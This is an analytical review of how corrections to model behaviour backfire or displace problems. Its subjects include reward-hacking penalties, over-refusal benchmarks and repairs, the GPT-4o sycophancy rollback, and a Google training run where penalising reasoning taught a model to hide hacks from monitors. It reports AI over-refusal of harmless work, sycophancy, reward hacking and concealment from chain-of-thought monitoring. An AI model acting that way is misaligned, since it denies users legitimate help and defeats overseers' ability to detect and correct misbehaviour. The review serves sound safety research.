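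These figures come from a model that had permission to cheat. Under neutral instructions and without reinforcement learning, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, so the experiment doesn't measure how common cheating is in ordinary use. A large weight also doesn't make every monitor effective. With a cruder detector based only on the program's text, cheating later returned to 46% of passing attempts despite a weight of 10. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) likewise reports that models still hacked in most training runs with simple penalties, while some better designs reduced hacking to its level before training.

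A penalty also requires a developer to know what to penalize. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a second language model look for new bad habits during training. Every five steps, it read 32 recent answers with their reward-model scores and could write one new penalty. Another model then checked every answer against the current list of penalties. A penalty was dropped once the habit it targeted disappeared from the sample.

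Without these penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the quality of the answers eventually fell. About 60% of counseling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every creative writing story came to include the word "galactic". Scores on an outside counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. With the penalties, they peaked at 3.92 and were still 3.84 near the end. A developer could have gained much of this improvement by stopping the ordinary training at its peak, but the penalties did better still. Creative writing showed the same pattern.

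The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that favored answers without the habits they had found, then started the training again. Quality rose and then fell as before, and the habits that emerged this time were mostly different, which looks like displacement from one set of faults to another. The repaired reward model was about as accurate as the old one on a test of ordinary comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%), so the new data had probably removed particular weaknesses without improving it overall.

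### Safety instructions in sixteen languages

The boldest claim of a backfire in this area concerns instructions given to a model after training. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents talking to each other and varied how many had safety instructions. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, had noticed that some patients learn to talk about remorse without changing their behavior, and suspected that safety instructions might affect AI systems similarly.

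The first study used 150 simulations and measured misconduct with an index of "collective pathology". Giving safety instructions to more agents lowered the score by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (p = .038). If the index measures what they were meant to reduce, the instructions backfired in Japanese, and the difference between the languages is too large to dismiss as noise.

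The evidence for the Japanese increase alone is much weaker. The p-value is only just below the usual threshold, and when Fukui repeated the test with three families of models, the English improvement appeared in all three but the Japanese reversal appeared in only one. Fukui also designed the index, a composite score that can rise either because agents treat each other worse or because they express agreement and disagreement differently in Japanese. People would need to check the conversations to tell which.

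A second study, with 1,174 simulations, extended the comparison to 16 languages. Eight showed the expected improvement, and Fukui groups the other eight as showing either an increase or no effect. That grouping may overstate how widespread the harm is, because an instruction that has no effect has failed but not backfired. The effect of the instructions varied between languages by more than chance would explain (p = .0003). Evidence for a proposed link between this variation and how readily a culture accepts unequal power was weaker (p = .064).

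Fukui then tried to correct the problem by telling agents to think and act as individuals. The agents given this instruction became the main source of the pathology it was meant to reduce. This could also be a backfire, but the evidence rests on the same index. Fukui preregistered all four studies, which makes it less likely that the results came from searching through many analyses, but preregistration can't show that the index measures harm. A replication in Japanese with several models and an independent measure would be more informative than adding a seventeenth language.

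## Benchmarks and audits of models that refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal is the standard example of overshoot in language models, and it is much easier to measure than the collective pathology in Fukui's simulations. Researchers write harmless requests that look dangerous, give them to a model and count the refusals.

*XSTest* (2023) introduced the first test made to detect refusals of harmless requests. Its 250 safe prompts use alarming words in innocent ways, and matching unsafe prompts use similar words to ask for something harmful. In an example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a user asks how to kill a Python process, and Llama 2 refuses to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning models react to particular words more than to the request.

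*OR-Bench* (2024) made the test much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts generated by a language model, including a subset of about 1,000 hard ones. It also has 600 toxic prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Other language models judged which prompts were harmless, so some refusals counted as errors may be reasonable responses to mislabeled prompts.

Two error rates are necessary to describe a model: the share of harmless requests it refuses and the share of harmful requests it answers harmfully. Suppose a model receives 100 requests of each kind. It refuses any request that looks more dangerous than some threshold. Safety training could lower the threshold, which means more refusals of both kinds, or it could improve the model's judgement of which requests are dangerous:

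| | Before safety training | After, with a lower threshold | After, with better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Share of all requests refused | 28% | 50% | 50% |

The overall refusal rate rises to 50% with either change, so it can't show which one occurred. The lower threshold also has a worse tradeoff in ordinary use than in the table, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. If 1 in 100 alarming requests is actually harmful, the lower threshold prevents 30 harmful answers per 10,000 alarming requests and adds 1,485 refusals of harmless ones. That might still be worthwhile if the harmful answers could help someone kill people, but not if they are merely rude.

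### A stricter model in biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions with the same structure: one about an ordinary human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one about a toxin or protein under the strictest controls. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the harmless versions, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both refused 100% of the most sensitive versions. Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 did not, 21 of them harmless, and there were no prompts that only Opus 4.6 usually refused.

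Opus 4.7 seems to have a lower threshold for refusing than Opus 4.6, without any better judgement. But Opus 4.6 already refused all of the most sensitive prompts, so the test left no room for improvement. Opus 4.7 may also be better at catching disguised requests, which the test doesn't include. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, which suggests that a filter around the model made many of them.

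Results from other models show how little the refusal rate reveals. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 92% of the harmless versions and 95% of the most sensitive ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Grok 4.20 refused 3% and 82%, respectively. But even the most sensitive prompts described legitimate research, so answering some of them isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Whether the trade-off holds across models

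Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models that anyone can download, using four sets of prompts and more than seven million answers. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. These are some of the results on *OR-Bench*:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
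| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all the models, the correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers was −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that the two errors are practically independent. That conclusion depends on one model, Airavata, which did badly on both. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.38, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers. With so few models, this could still be chance. Unsafe answers were also measured unreliably. When a second language model judged the same answers, the two judges' harmful-answer rates correlated at only 0.36, compared with 0.99 for over-refusal, and that much noise would make any real relationship look weaker.

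*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a much stronger trade-off, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal. Different definitions of safety may explain part of the difference. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe, whereas the safety score in *SSP-Bench* seems to depend on refusals, and a model that refuses readily will refuse both harmful and harmless prompts.

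Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer makes one model stricter, because models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as in how readily they refuse. Telling them apart better reduces both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. The Qwen model had low rates of both on this test, but its developers might still have faced a trade-off if they had wanted to reduce its unsafe answers further.

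Most of the audited models are small and old. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six newer ones in August 2026. None refused more than 2.8% of the safe prompts from *XSTest*, so that test no longer distinguishes them well. On the hard prompts from *OR-Bench*, written refusals ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 5 to 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A separate filter blocked another 17% of the prompts before Opus 5 could finish an answer, so retraining the model would remove only about a quarter of its refusals. Ordinary users would see much lower rates, because the hard set consists of prompts that are difficult for strong models.

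*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less by default than their predecessors. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares defences that developers can add around a finished model. The most conservative ones often refused safe prompts, which is overshoot rather than backfire, despite the paper's title. A defence that paraphrases the user's prompt seldom refused safe prompts, but it was also worse at stopping unsafe ones.

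### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Developers usually teach refusal by training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the harmless task of making a video. Training links all of these to refusal, so the model may later refuse an honest request that contains the same phrase or task.

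To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became opening one legally. A version of Llama 3 with most of its safety training undone refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests before it was trained on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests, and 71% afterward. When GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned-up requests to have less in common with the originals, refusals fell to 45%. This fits the explanation, although the last rewrites were also vaguer, which may have made them seem less risky.

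Models' internal representations provide similar evidence. A language model represents a request as long lists of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. Xue and colleagues found that the harmless questions a model refused had representations closer to those of the cleaned-up requests than the harmless questions it answered did. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) had earlier selected harmless prompts near a model's internal boundary between safe and unsafe requests, and found that models refused them much more often than ordinary test prompts.

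Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked refusals during safety training and found that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless but alarming ones rose together. They explain this by the prompts' gradients, the directions in which training on each prompt changes the model's internal numbers. If two prompts have similar gradients, teaching the model to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. The gradients for the two kinds of prompt were highly similar when safety training began and stayed so throughout, though the researchers measured this with only 25 prompts of each kind.

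Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, made the argument more precise in October 2026. For a harmless request, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. A small training step of size η on harmful examples then changes m as follows:

change in m ≈ η × (g_refuse · g_harm − g_help · g_harm)

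Here g_harm is the combined gradient of the harmful examples, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing the harmless request and for helping with it. The dot product is larger when two gradients point in more similar directions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, g_harm was more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, so each step made refusal more likely. The harmful examples' gradients were also very similar to each other, presumably because refusals use much the same words, so their effects added up.

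The two papers differ on how well the model separates harmful prompts from alarming but harmless ones. Lu and colleagues blame a similarity that the model learned before safety training, and report that its internal features often fail to separate the two kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues found that the two kinds were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. Their evidence for the overlap is fairly weak, because it comes from plots that reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and groups that overlap in a plot may still be separate in the model. They also argue that separating the representations isn't enough, because the gradients of harmful examples would still push the model toward refusal. Both groups think the gradients are part of the problem.

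### Repairs during training

Each explanation led to a repair. In trigger-aware training, Xue and colleagues added the cleaned-up requests, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training, called contrastive refinement, that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones. GOAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, separates these representations during safety training. For the alarming but harmless examples, it also removes the part of the gradient that lies along the main directions of the gradients from harmful examples.

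The table shows both errors, first with ordinary safety training and then with the repair. The harmless prompts are the hard ones from *OR-Bench*, but the harmful prompts and the methods of scoring vary, so the rows are not comparable with each other:

| Repair and model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger-aware training, Llama 3 | 99.9% → 59% | 0% → 3% |
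| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| Contrastive refinement, Llama 3 | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| GOAL, Llama 2 | 34% → 23% | 4% → 4% |

All three repairs reduced over-refusal with little or no loss of safety. However, Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below their level before safety training, but in their own figures, refusals of these prompts rose from 17% before training to 59% after training with the repair. The ordinary training they compared it with was also unusually bad, producing a model that refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems. In a reinforcement-learning version without this fault, their method still cut refusals of the hard prompts from 98% to 57%, but harmful answers on the largest safety test rose from 8% to 25%.

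Xue et al. and Lu et al. detected refusals by looking for phrases typical of refusals, which can be misleading. On Jordan's prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, while judges who considered the whole answer put it at 21%. The model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway.

In the GOAL experiment, ordinary training that included alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers achieved most of the improvement. The original Llama 2 model refused 74% of the hard prompts. Ordinary training on 500 examples, 100 of them such requests, reduced this to 34%, and GOAL reduced it to 23%. Contrastive learning alone reduced it to 31% and the gradient correction alone to 28%, so both parts of GOAL seem to help.

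### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completions avoid the all-or-nothing choice between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a technical question about igniting fireworks material that OpenAI's o3 answered in full. The model refused a blunter request for the same information because its training had taught it to judge the user's intent, which is easy to disguise.

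The new method scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. For a risky question, a detailed answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, giving a reward of 0.3. A general overview might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, giving 0.1. Training therefore favors the overview. If the question is harmless, a full answer can earn a reward of 1, so refusing has no advantage.

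Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. Human reviewers rated 87% of the refusal-trained model's answers safe, compared with 90% of the safe-completion model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, had a similar advantage over o3, but those models also differ in many other ways.

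The published results include no over-refusal rate, and the helpfulness scores can't replace one because they give credit for refusals that offer useful alternatives. GPT-5 declined to give the figures requested in the fireworks question and suggested other sources. For someone who runs fireworks displays, that would be a new over-refusal, though more useful than a bare apology.

### Whether over-refusal can backfire

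Over-refusal would cause a true backfire if it drove enough people to less restrictive models to raise the total number of harmful answers. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests, and stricter training reduces this to 2% but also makes it refuse more harmless requests. Some users get annoyed and switch to a model that answers 99% of harmful requests. If more than about 3% of the people with harmful requests switch for this reason, the total number of harmful answers rises.

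No one seems to have published a measurement of how many people switch to less careful models, but such models are available. When Weidener and colleagues tried 15 clearly harmful prompts five times each, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused only one of the 75 attempts. These models also refused almost none of the harmless research prompts, so a biologist tired of refusals would have good reason to choose one of them.

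A biologist with honest aims does no harm by switching to a less strict model, and someone set on a harmful project already has a reason to leave a strict one, because it refuses the harmful requests themselves. Over-refusal would therefore matter most for people who switch for innocent reasons and later ask for something dangerous. A company could measure how many users leave by randomly assigning some to a stricter version, but it couldn't see what they later asked another company's model.

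## Incidents reported by AI developers

Developers sometimes run A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI ran one on an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw the update because the new version flattered users.

### The GPT-4o update

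The update was meant to make the model's personality "more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks", according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update combined several changes that OpenAI had developed and tested separately, involving user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

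OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users can favor answers that agree with them.

This would explain why each change looked harmless alone. Suppose the main signal scores candid answers 1 point higher than flattering ones, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves candid answers 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put flattering answers 0.2 points ahead, so training begins to favor them.

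The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

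The tests before launch had mostly looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The A/B test recorded thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. These measures were close to what the new signal had trained the model to improve, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers were good for users. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

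The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over these testers. It clearly was a mistake in this case, but the warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did then. Some testers were worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. To decide how much weight such a vague complaint deserves, one would need to know how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine.

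The best evidence about the cause is that the earlier version gave more balanced answers, so the update as a whole was almost certainly responsible. But neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings or any other change. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes only that each change "may have played a part". It could have tested the explanation by retraining the update several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring sycophancy in each version.

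OpenAI also explained the cause differently in the two accounts. In April, it described thumbs ratings as a normal part of its training and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May, it described the ratings as an additional signal introduced in this update and attributed the problem to several changes. Both descriptions of the ratings could be true if earlier models had learned from them less directly.

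Strictly speaking, the increase in sycophancy was a side effect, but the update apparently undid part of a correction that had been working. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its main reward signal had restrained it.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI made many promises in its two accounts. Three later OpenAI documents show what happened to some of them: the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which is the safety report for its next major model; an addendum published after OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025; and *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a safety document for a 2026 update. *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) covers another of the promises.

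| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a launch | OpenAI published sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Train models away from sycophancy | GPT-5's training included a sycophancy score |
| Let users choose between personalities | Four new options came with GPT-5 |
| Test for problems beyond sycophancy | Tests on mental health and emotional reliance followed by October 2025 |
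| Say more about smaller updates | The August 2026 update came with its own safety document |
| Let volunteers try models before launch | Hard to judge, since OpenAI promised this only "in some cases" |
| Block launches over bad behavior, even if A/B tests look good | Hard to check from outside |
| Give more weight to expert testers and to long-term satisfaction | Hard to check from outside |

OpenAI's promise to block launches matters most, because in April 2025 the company launched an update despite a warning. The promise is also among the hardest to verify, since the public may never hear about a bad update that OpenAI holds back.

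OpenAI got encouraging results when it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

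The A/B results are the better evidence because they come from a random sample of answers to real users. But if the measure in these tests resembled the score used in training, both could have missed subtler flattery, which would be displacement. The published sycophancy results also omit how often GPT-5 contradicted users who were right, so they can't rule out overshoot. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how far GPT-5 was from the version that OpenAI withdrew in April.

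### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which can be explicit. OpenAI has seen models write "Let's hack" when they planned to subvert a task.

In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage hacking, but whatever assigned the penalty could see the reasoning, so the model could also lose reward for discussing a hack.

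Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main results. To estimate the effect of such training, Google examined an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

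Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning taught the model to stop discussing its hacks. It also makes it unlikely that the model used fewer hacking terms just because it had practiced the trick many times and no longer needed to spell it out. However, the comparison includes only one run of each kind, and the model may have replaced obvious words with milder ones that a careful monitor could still recognize.

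The evidence that the penalty increased hacking is much weaker. The 26% rise is measured from the beginning of the run to its end, and reinforcement learning can increase hacking without a penalty, as it did in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. The rise might have been larger without the penalty.

Google would need a third run, with no penalty, to find out whether the penalty itself backfired. The two existing runs apparently differed in whether the grader saw the reasoning, so even a full count of hacks in both would show only the effect of exposing the reasoning. The result so far is best described as displacement, from hacks that the model discussed to hacks that it didn't.

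Google's three figures are hard to reconcile. If the number of hacks rose by 26% while the share that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled and mentioned hacks would have fallen by only 10%, yet hacking terms fell by 61%. If mentioned hacks also fell by 61%, the same change in the unmentioned share would mean that the total number of hacks fell by nearly half.

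These answers contradict each other because the three figures count different things. A solution can have features associated with hacking and still be honest. A model can also use several hacking terms while discussing one hack, or while considering a hack that it then rejects. Each figure is informative by itself, but together they don't give a total for hacking or hidden hacking.

Earlier research by OpenAI also found that strong direct pressure on a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

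Weaker pressure may do less damage. In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during parts of their training, a mistake it found with a new automated system. The company saw no clear decline in how well the reasoning revealed misconduct, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, and seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on its scores. This may explain the difference from Google's run. Google specifically penalized hacking, so a model that openly discussed a hack probably risked losing more reward. The companies also used different models and measures, so this explanation is uncertain.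 Such accidents are apparently not rare, since Redwood Research notes that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of three models to graders in 8% of their reinforcement-learning episodes.

### Gemini's image generator

An earlier incident involved the image generator that Google added to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Image generators had often drawn a narrow range of people when a request didn't specify their appearance, for example by showing almost every doctor as a white man, so Google had tuned this one to show people of varied ethnicity.

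Users soon found that Gemini also varied people's appearance when the request was for historical people whose appearance was known. Requests for German soldiers from 1943 produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founders produced similar errors. Gemini also refused some ordinary requests, including some for pictures of white people.

The problem came to Google's attention through a public outcry after users shared the pictures on social media. On 22 February the company stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that the tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range of people. He added that the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, so it treated harmless requests as sensitive.

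Raghavan's post did not compare versions with and without the tuning. A comparison is hardly necessary for the false pictures, because anyone who knows some history can see that they are wrong, and image generators without such tuning usually made the opposite mistake. The cause of the refusals is less clear. Google had also tuned Gemini to avoid violent and sexual images and pictures of real people, so the excessive caution may have had little to do with the attempt to increase diversity.

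The false pictures look like overshoot if the original lack of variety became less common. It probably did, but showing this would take figures for requests that leave people's appearance open, such as a request for a picture of a doctor. Google could have given these requests to versions with and without the tuning to check whether the tuning increased variety. It could also have given both versions requests in which a historical setting determined what people should look like, to measure how much the tuning increased false pictures.

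Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024, at first for some paying users.

### What developers' reports leave out

Developers can see what outsiders can't, such as reward signals, unreleased versions of a model and random samples of real conversations. Only Google, for example, could have reported its comparison run. A company's admission that something went wrong is fairly credible because it is embarrassing, but the company's explanation deserves less trust because it would prefer to blame something it has already fixed.

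OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update don't give a sycophancy rate for the withdrawn version, so outsiders can't tell how much the update increased sycophancy. They also omit the weights of the reward signals before and after the change, which outsiders would need to check whether the main signal lost as much influence as OpenAI believes.

Developers also can't report failures that they haven't noticed. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. It also told readers to take account of evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

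Developers can also withhold, for commercial reasons, the number a conclusion depends on. Redwood Research largely agreed with OpenAI that accidentally grading reasoning had probably done little harm. The general measure of how well the reasoning revealed misconduct had stayed fairly constant, and OpenAI found no effect on that measure when it repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant. But Redwood Research described a kind of harm that these checks could miss.

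The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases, it would penalize 15 of every million attempts. That is far too few to change the average score noticeably. But the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal if training included enough attempts. For example, 100 million attempts would include 1,500 penalties.

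OpenAI's staff know how much training there was, but they left it out of their report because it is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research guessed there was about a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress remarks about dangerous goals or other worrying things. Its staff had seen a draft of the report, and OpenAI added answers to their most important questions before publication. Redwood Research still thought the report would convince readers who trusted OpenAI about the missing information, but not readers who suspected it of choosing evidence selectively.

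## How often corrections backfire and what predicts it

An estimate of how often corrections backfire needs a collection that somebody put together without regard to the results.

Osman, McLachlan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Behavioural Changes That Fail*, searched for studies of behavioral interventions from 2008 to 2019 and kept only those that mentioned backfires, spillovers, rebounds or boomerang effects, which left 65 articles. Of these, 26 (40%) tested social norms or comparisons, such as telling households how much energy their neighbors use. Because the search left out studies that didn't mention these problems, it can't show how often such messages backfire. The 26 articles would be 26% of the research if researchers published 100 studies of such messages in those years, but about 1% if they published 2,000.

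Osman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no base rate, and suggest that social comparisons may be common in their sample because these interventions are cheap and popular. Queen Mary University of London nevertheless announced the paper with the claim that some types of intervention "were more likely to fail". The 65 articles help identify kinds of failure, but they don't support that claim.

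### Collections that include the successes

Many governments have "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, emails and forms. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial that two American units ran between 2015 and July 2019. Both units recorded all their trials whatever the outcome, and 87% had never appeared in an academic paper. The main analysis compares 126 randomised trials, covering more than 23 million participants, with 26 similar trials from academic journals.

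On average, the units' nudges increased the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in the journals. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) also counted the significantly harmful results, in the supplement to the published version. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, made a similar count for crime prevention programmes, using 15 systematic reviews that covered 574 studies:

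| Collection | Results | Significantly harmful | Expected if nothing had any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US nudge units | 241 | 13 (5.4%) | about 6 |
| Nudges in academic journals | 74 | 0 | about 2 |
| Crime prevention programmes | 645 | 22 (3.4%) | about 16 |

The last column is 2.5% of the results, the share that would look significantly harmful by chance if none of the interventions had any effect. The true number of false alarms is probably lower, because interventions that help people seldom look harmful by accident. At least seven of the nudge units' 13 harmful results are therefore probably real, which suggests that about 3% to 5% of the nudges did detectable harm. This estimate is rough, partly because many trials compared several nudges with the same control group, so one unusual control group could have produced more than one of the harmful results. The trials could also have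 missed small harms, since a typical one had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.8 percentage points.

Some of these harmful results are not backfires in the ordinary sense. For 39% of the nudges, the control group also received some communication, such as the agency's usual letter. A harmful result there shows that the nudge did worse than the control group's communication, not that people would have behaved better with none. Many nudges also encourage something good, such as vaccination, so a harmful result counts as a backfire only if the target behavior is defined as the failure to do it, such as not getting vaccinated.

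The absence of harmful results in the journals is weak evidence that published nudges are safer. Even if none of the 74 published nudges had any effect, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing no significant harm. The journal trials were also less able to detect small harms, because they had a median of 484 people per treatment group, compared with about 10,000 in the nudge units. Selective publication is another likely reason. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result were only about a tenth as likely to reach a journal as trials with one. In the published version of *RCTs to scale*, they attribute about 70% of the gap in average effects to selective publication. The published record may therefore understate how often nudges backfire. It may overstate how often corrections of false beliefs do, because a correction that strengthened a belief made a more surprising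 paper than one that worked.

The crime figures are close to what chance could produce. Nineteen of the 22 harmful results came from studies without random assignment, so the treated offenders may have been more likely to reoffend from the start. But the rate of harmful results varied widely between programmes. Two of the seven studies of prison visits found significant harm, as did five of the 32 studies of military-style boot camps. None of the 57 studies of cognitive-behavioral therapy or the 20 studies of mentoring did. The count excludes the Cambridge-Somerville study and the Adolescent Transitions Program because none of the 15 reviews included them.

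Even a complete collection of trials can miss harm if the trials are imprecise. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials that a British and an American funder commissioned to test ways of raising school achievement. The average benefit was 0.06 standard deviations, but the average confidence interval was 0.30 wide. If a programme lowered achievement by 0.06, a trial of that precision would have about a 12% chance of finding statistically significant harm.

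Software companies can run much larger tests, and Microsoft's results are less encouraging. According to slides by Microsoft's Dmitriev (2016), about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested had a significantly positive effect, a third had no significant effect and a third had a significantly negative effect. Microsoft's Bing team (2013) reported an even lower success rate for its search engine. These ideas were mostly new product features rather than corrections, and very large tests can detect harms that a nudge unit would miss. Still, the developers presumably expected their ideas to help, so the figures are a reason not to trust such expectations.

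AI training has no such register. Developers publish safety reports on new models and occasionally admit to an accident, but they don't list every correction they tried and how it turned out. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many changes to its reward signals caused no trouble for each one like the GPT-4o update. The experiments described above can't show how often corrections backfire either, because researchers often chose their tasks and training data to produce the problem they wanted to study.

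### What the two taxonomies classify

Osman and colleagues sort failures into eight types. Six mainly describe outcomes:

- The intervention has no effect.
- It backfires.
- It works, but a harmful side effect cancels the benefit.
- It has no effect on the target but a helpful side effect.
- It changes only a proxy, such as the number of registered organ donors but not the number of donations.
- It works at first, but people's later behavior undoes the benefit.

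The other two types describe causes. In one, the surroundings don't support the change. For example, Croatia made people organ donors by default in the 1980s, but donations barely rose for several years because hospitals weren't equipped for them. In the other, the intervention provokes opposition, as when drinks companies fight a sugar tax.

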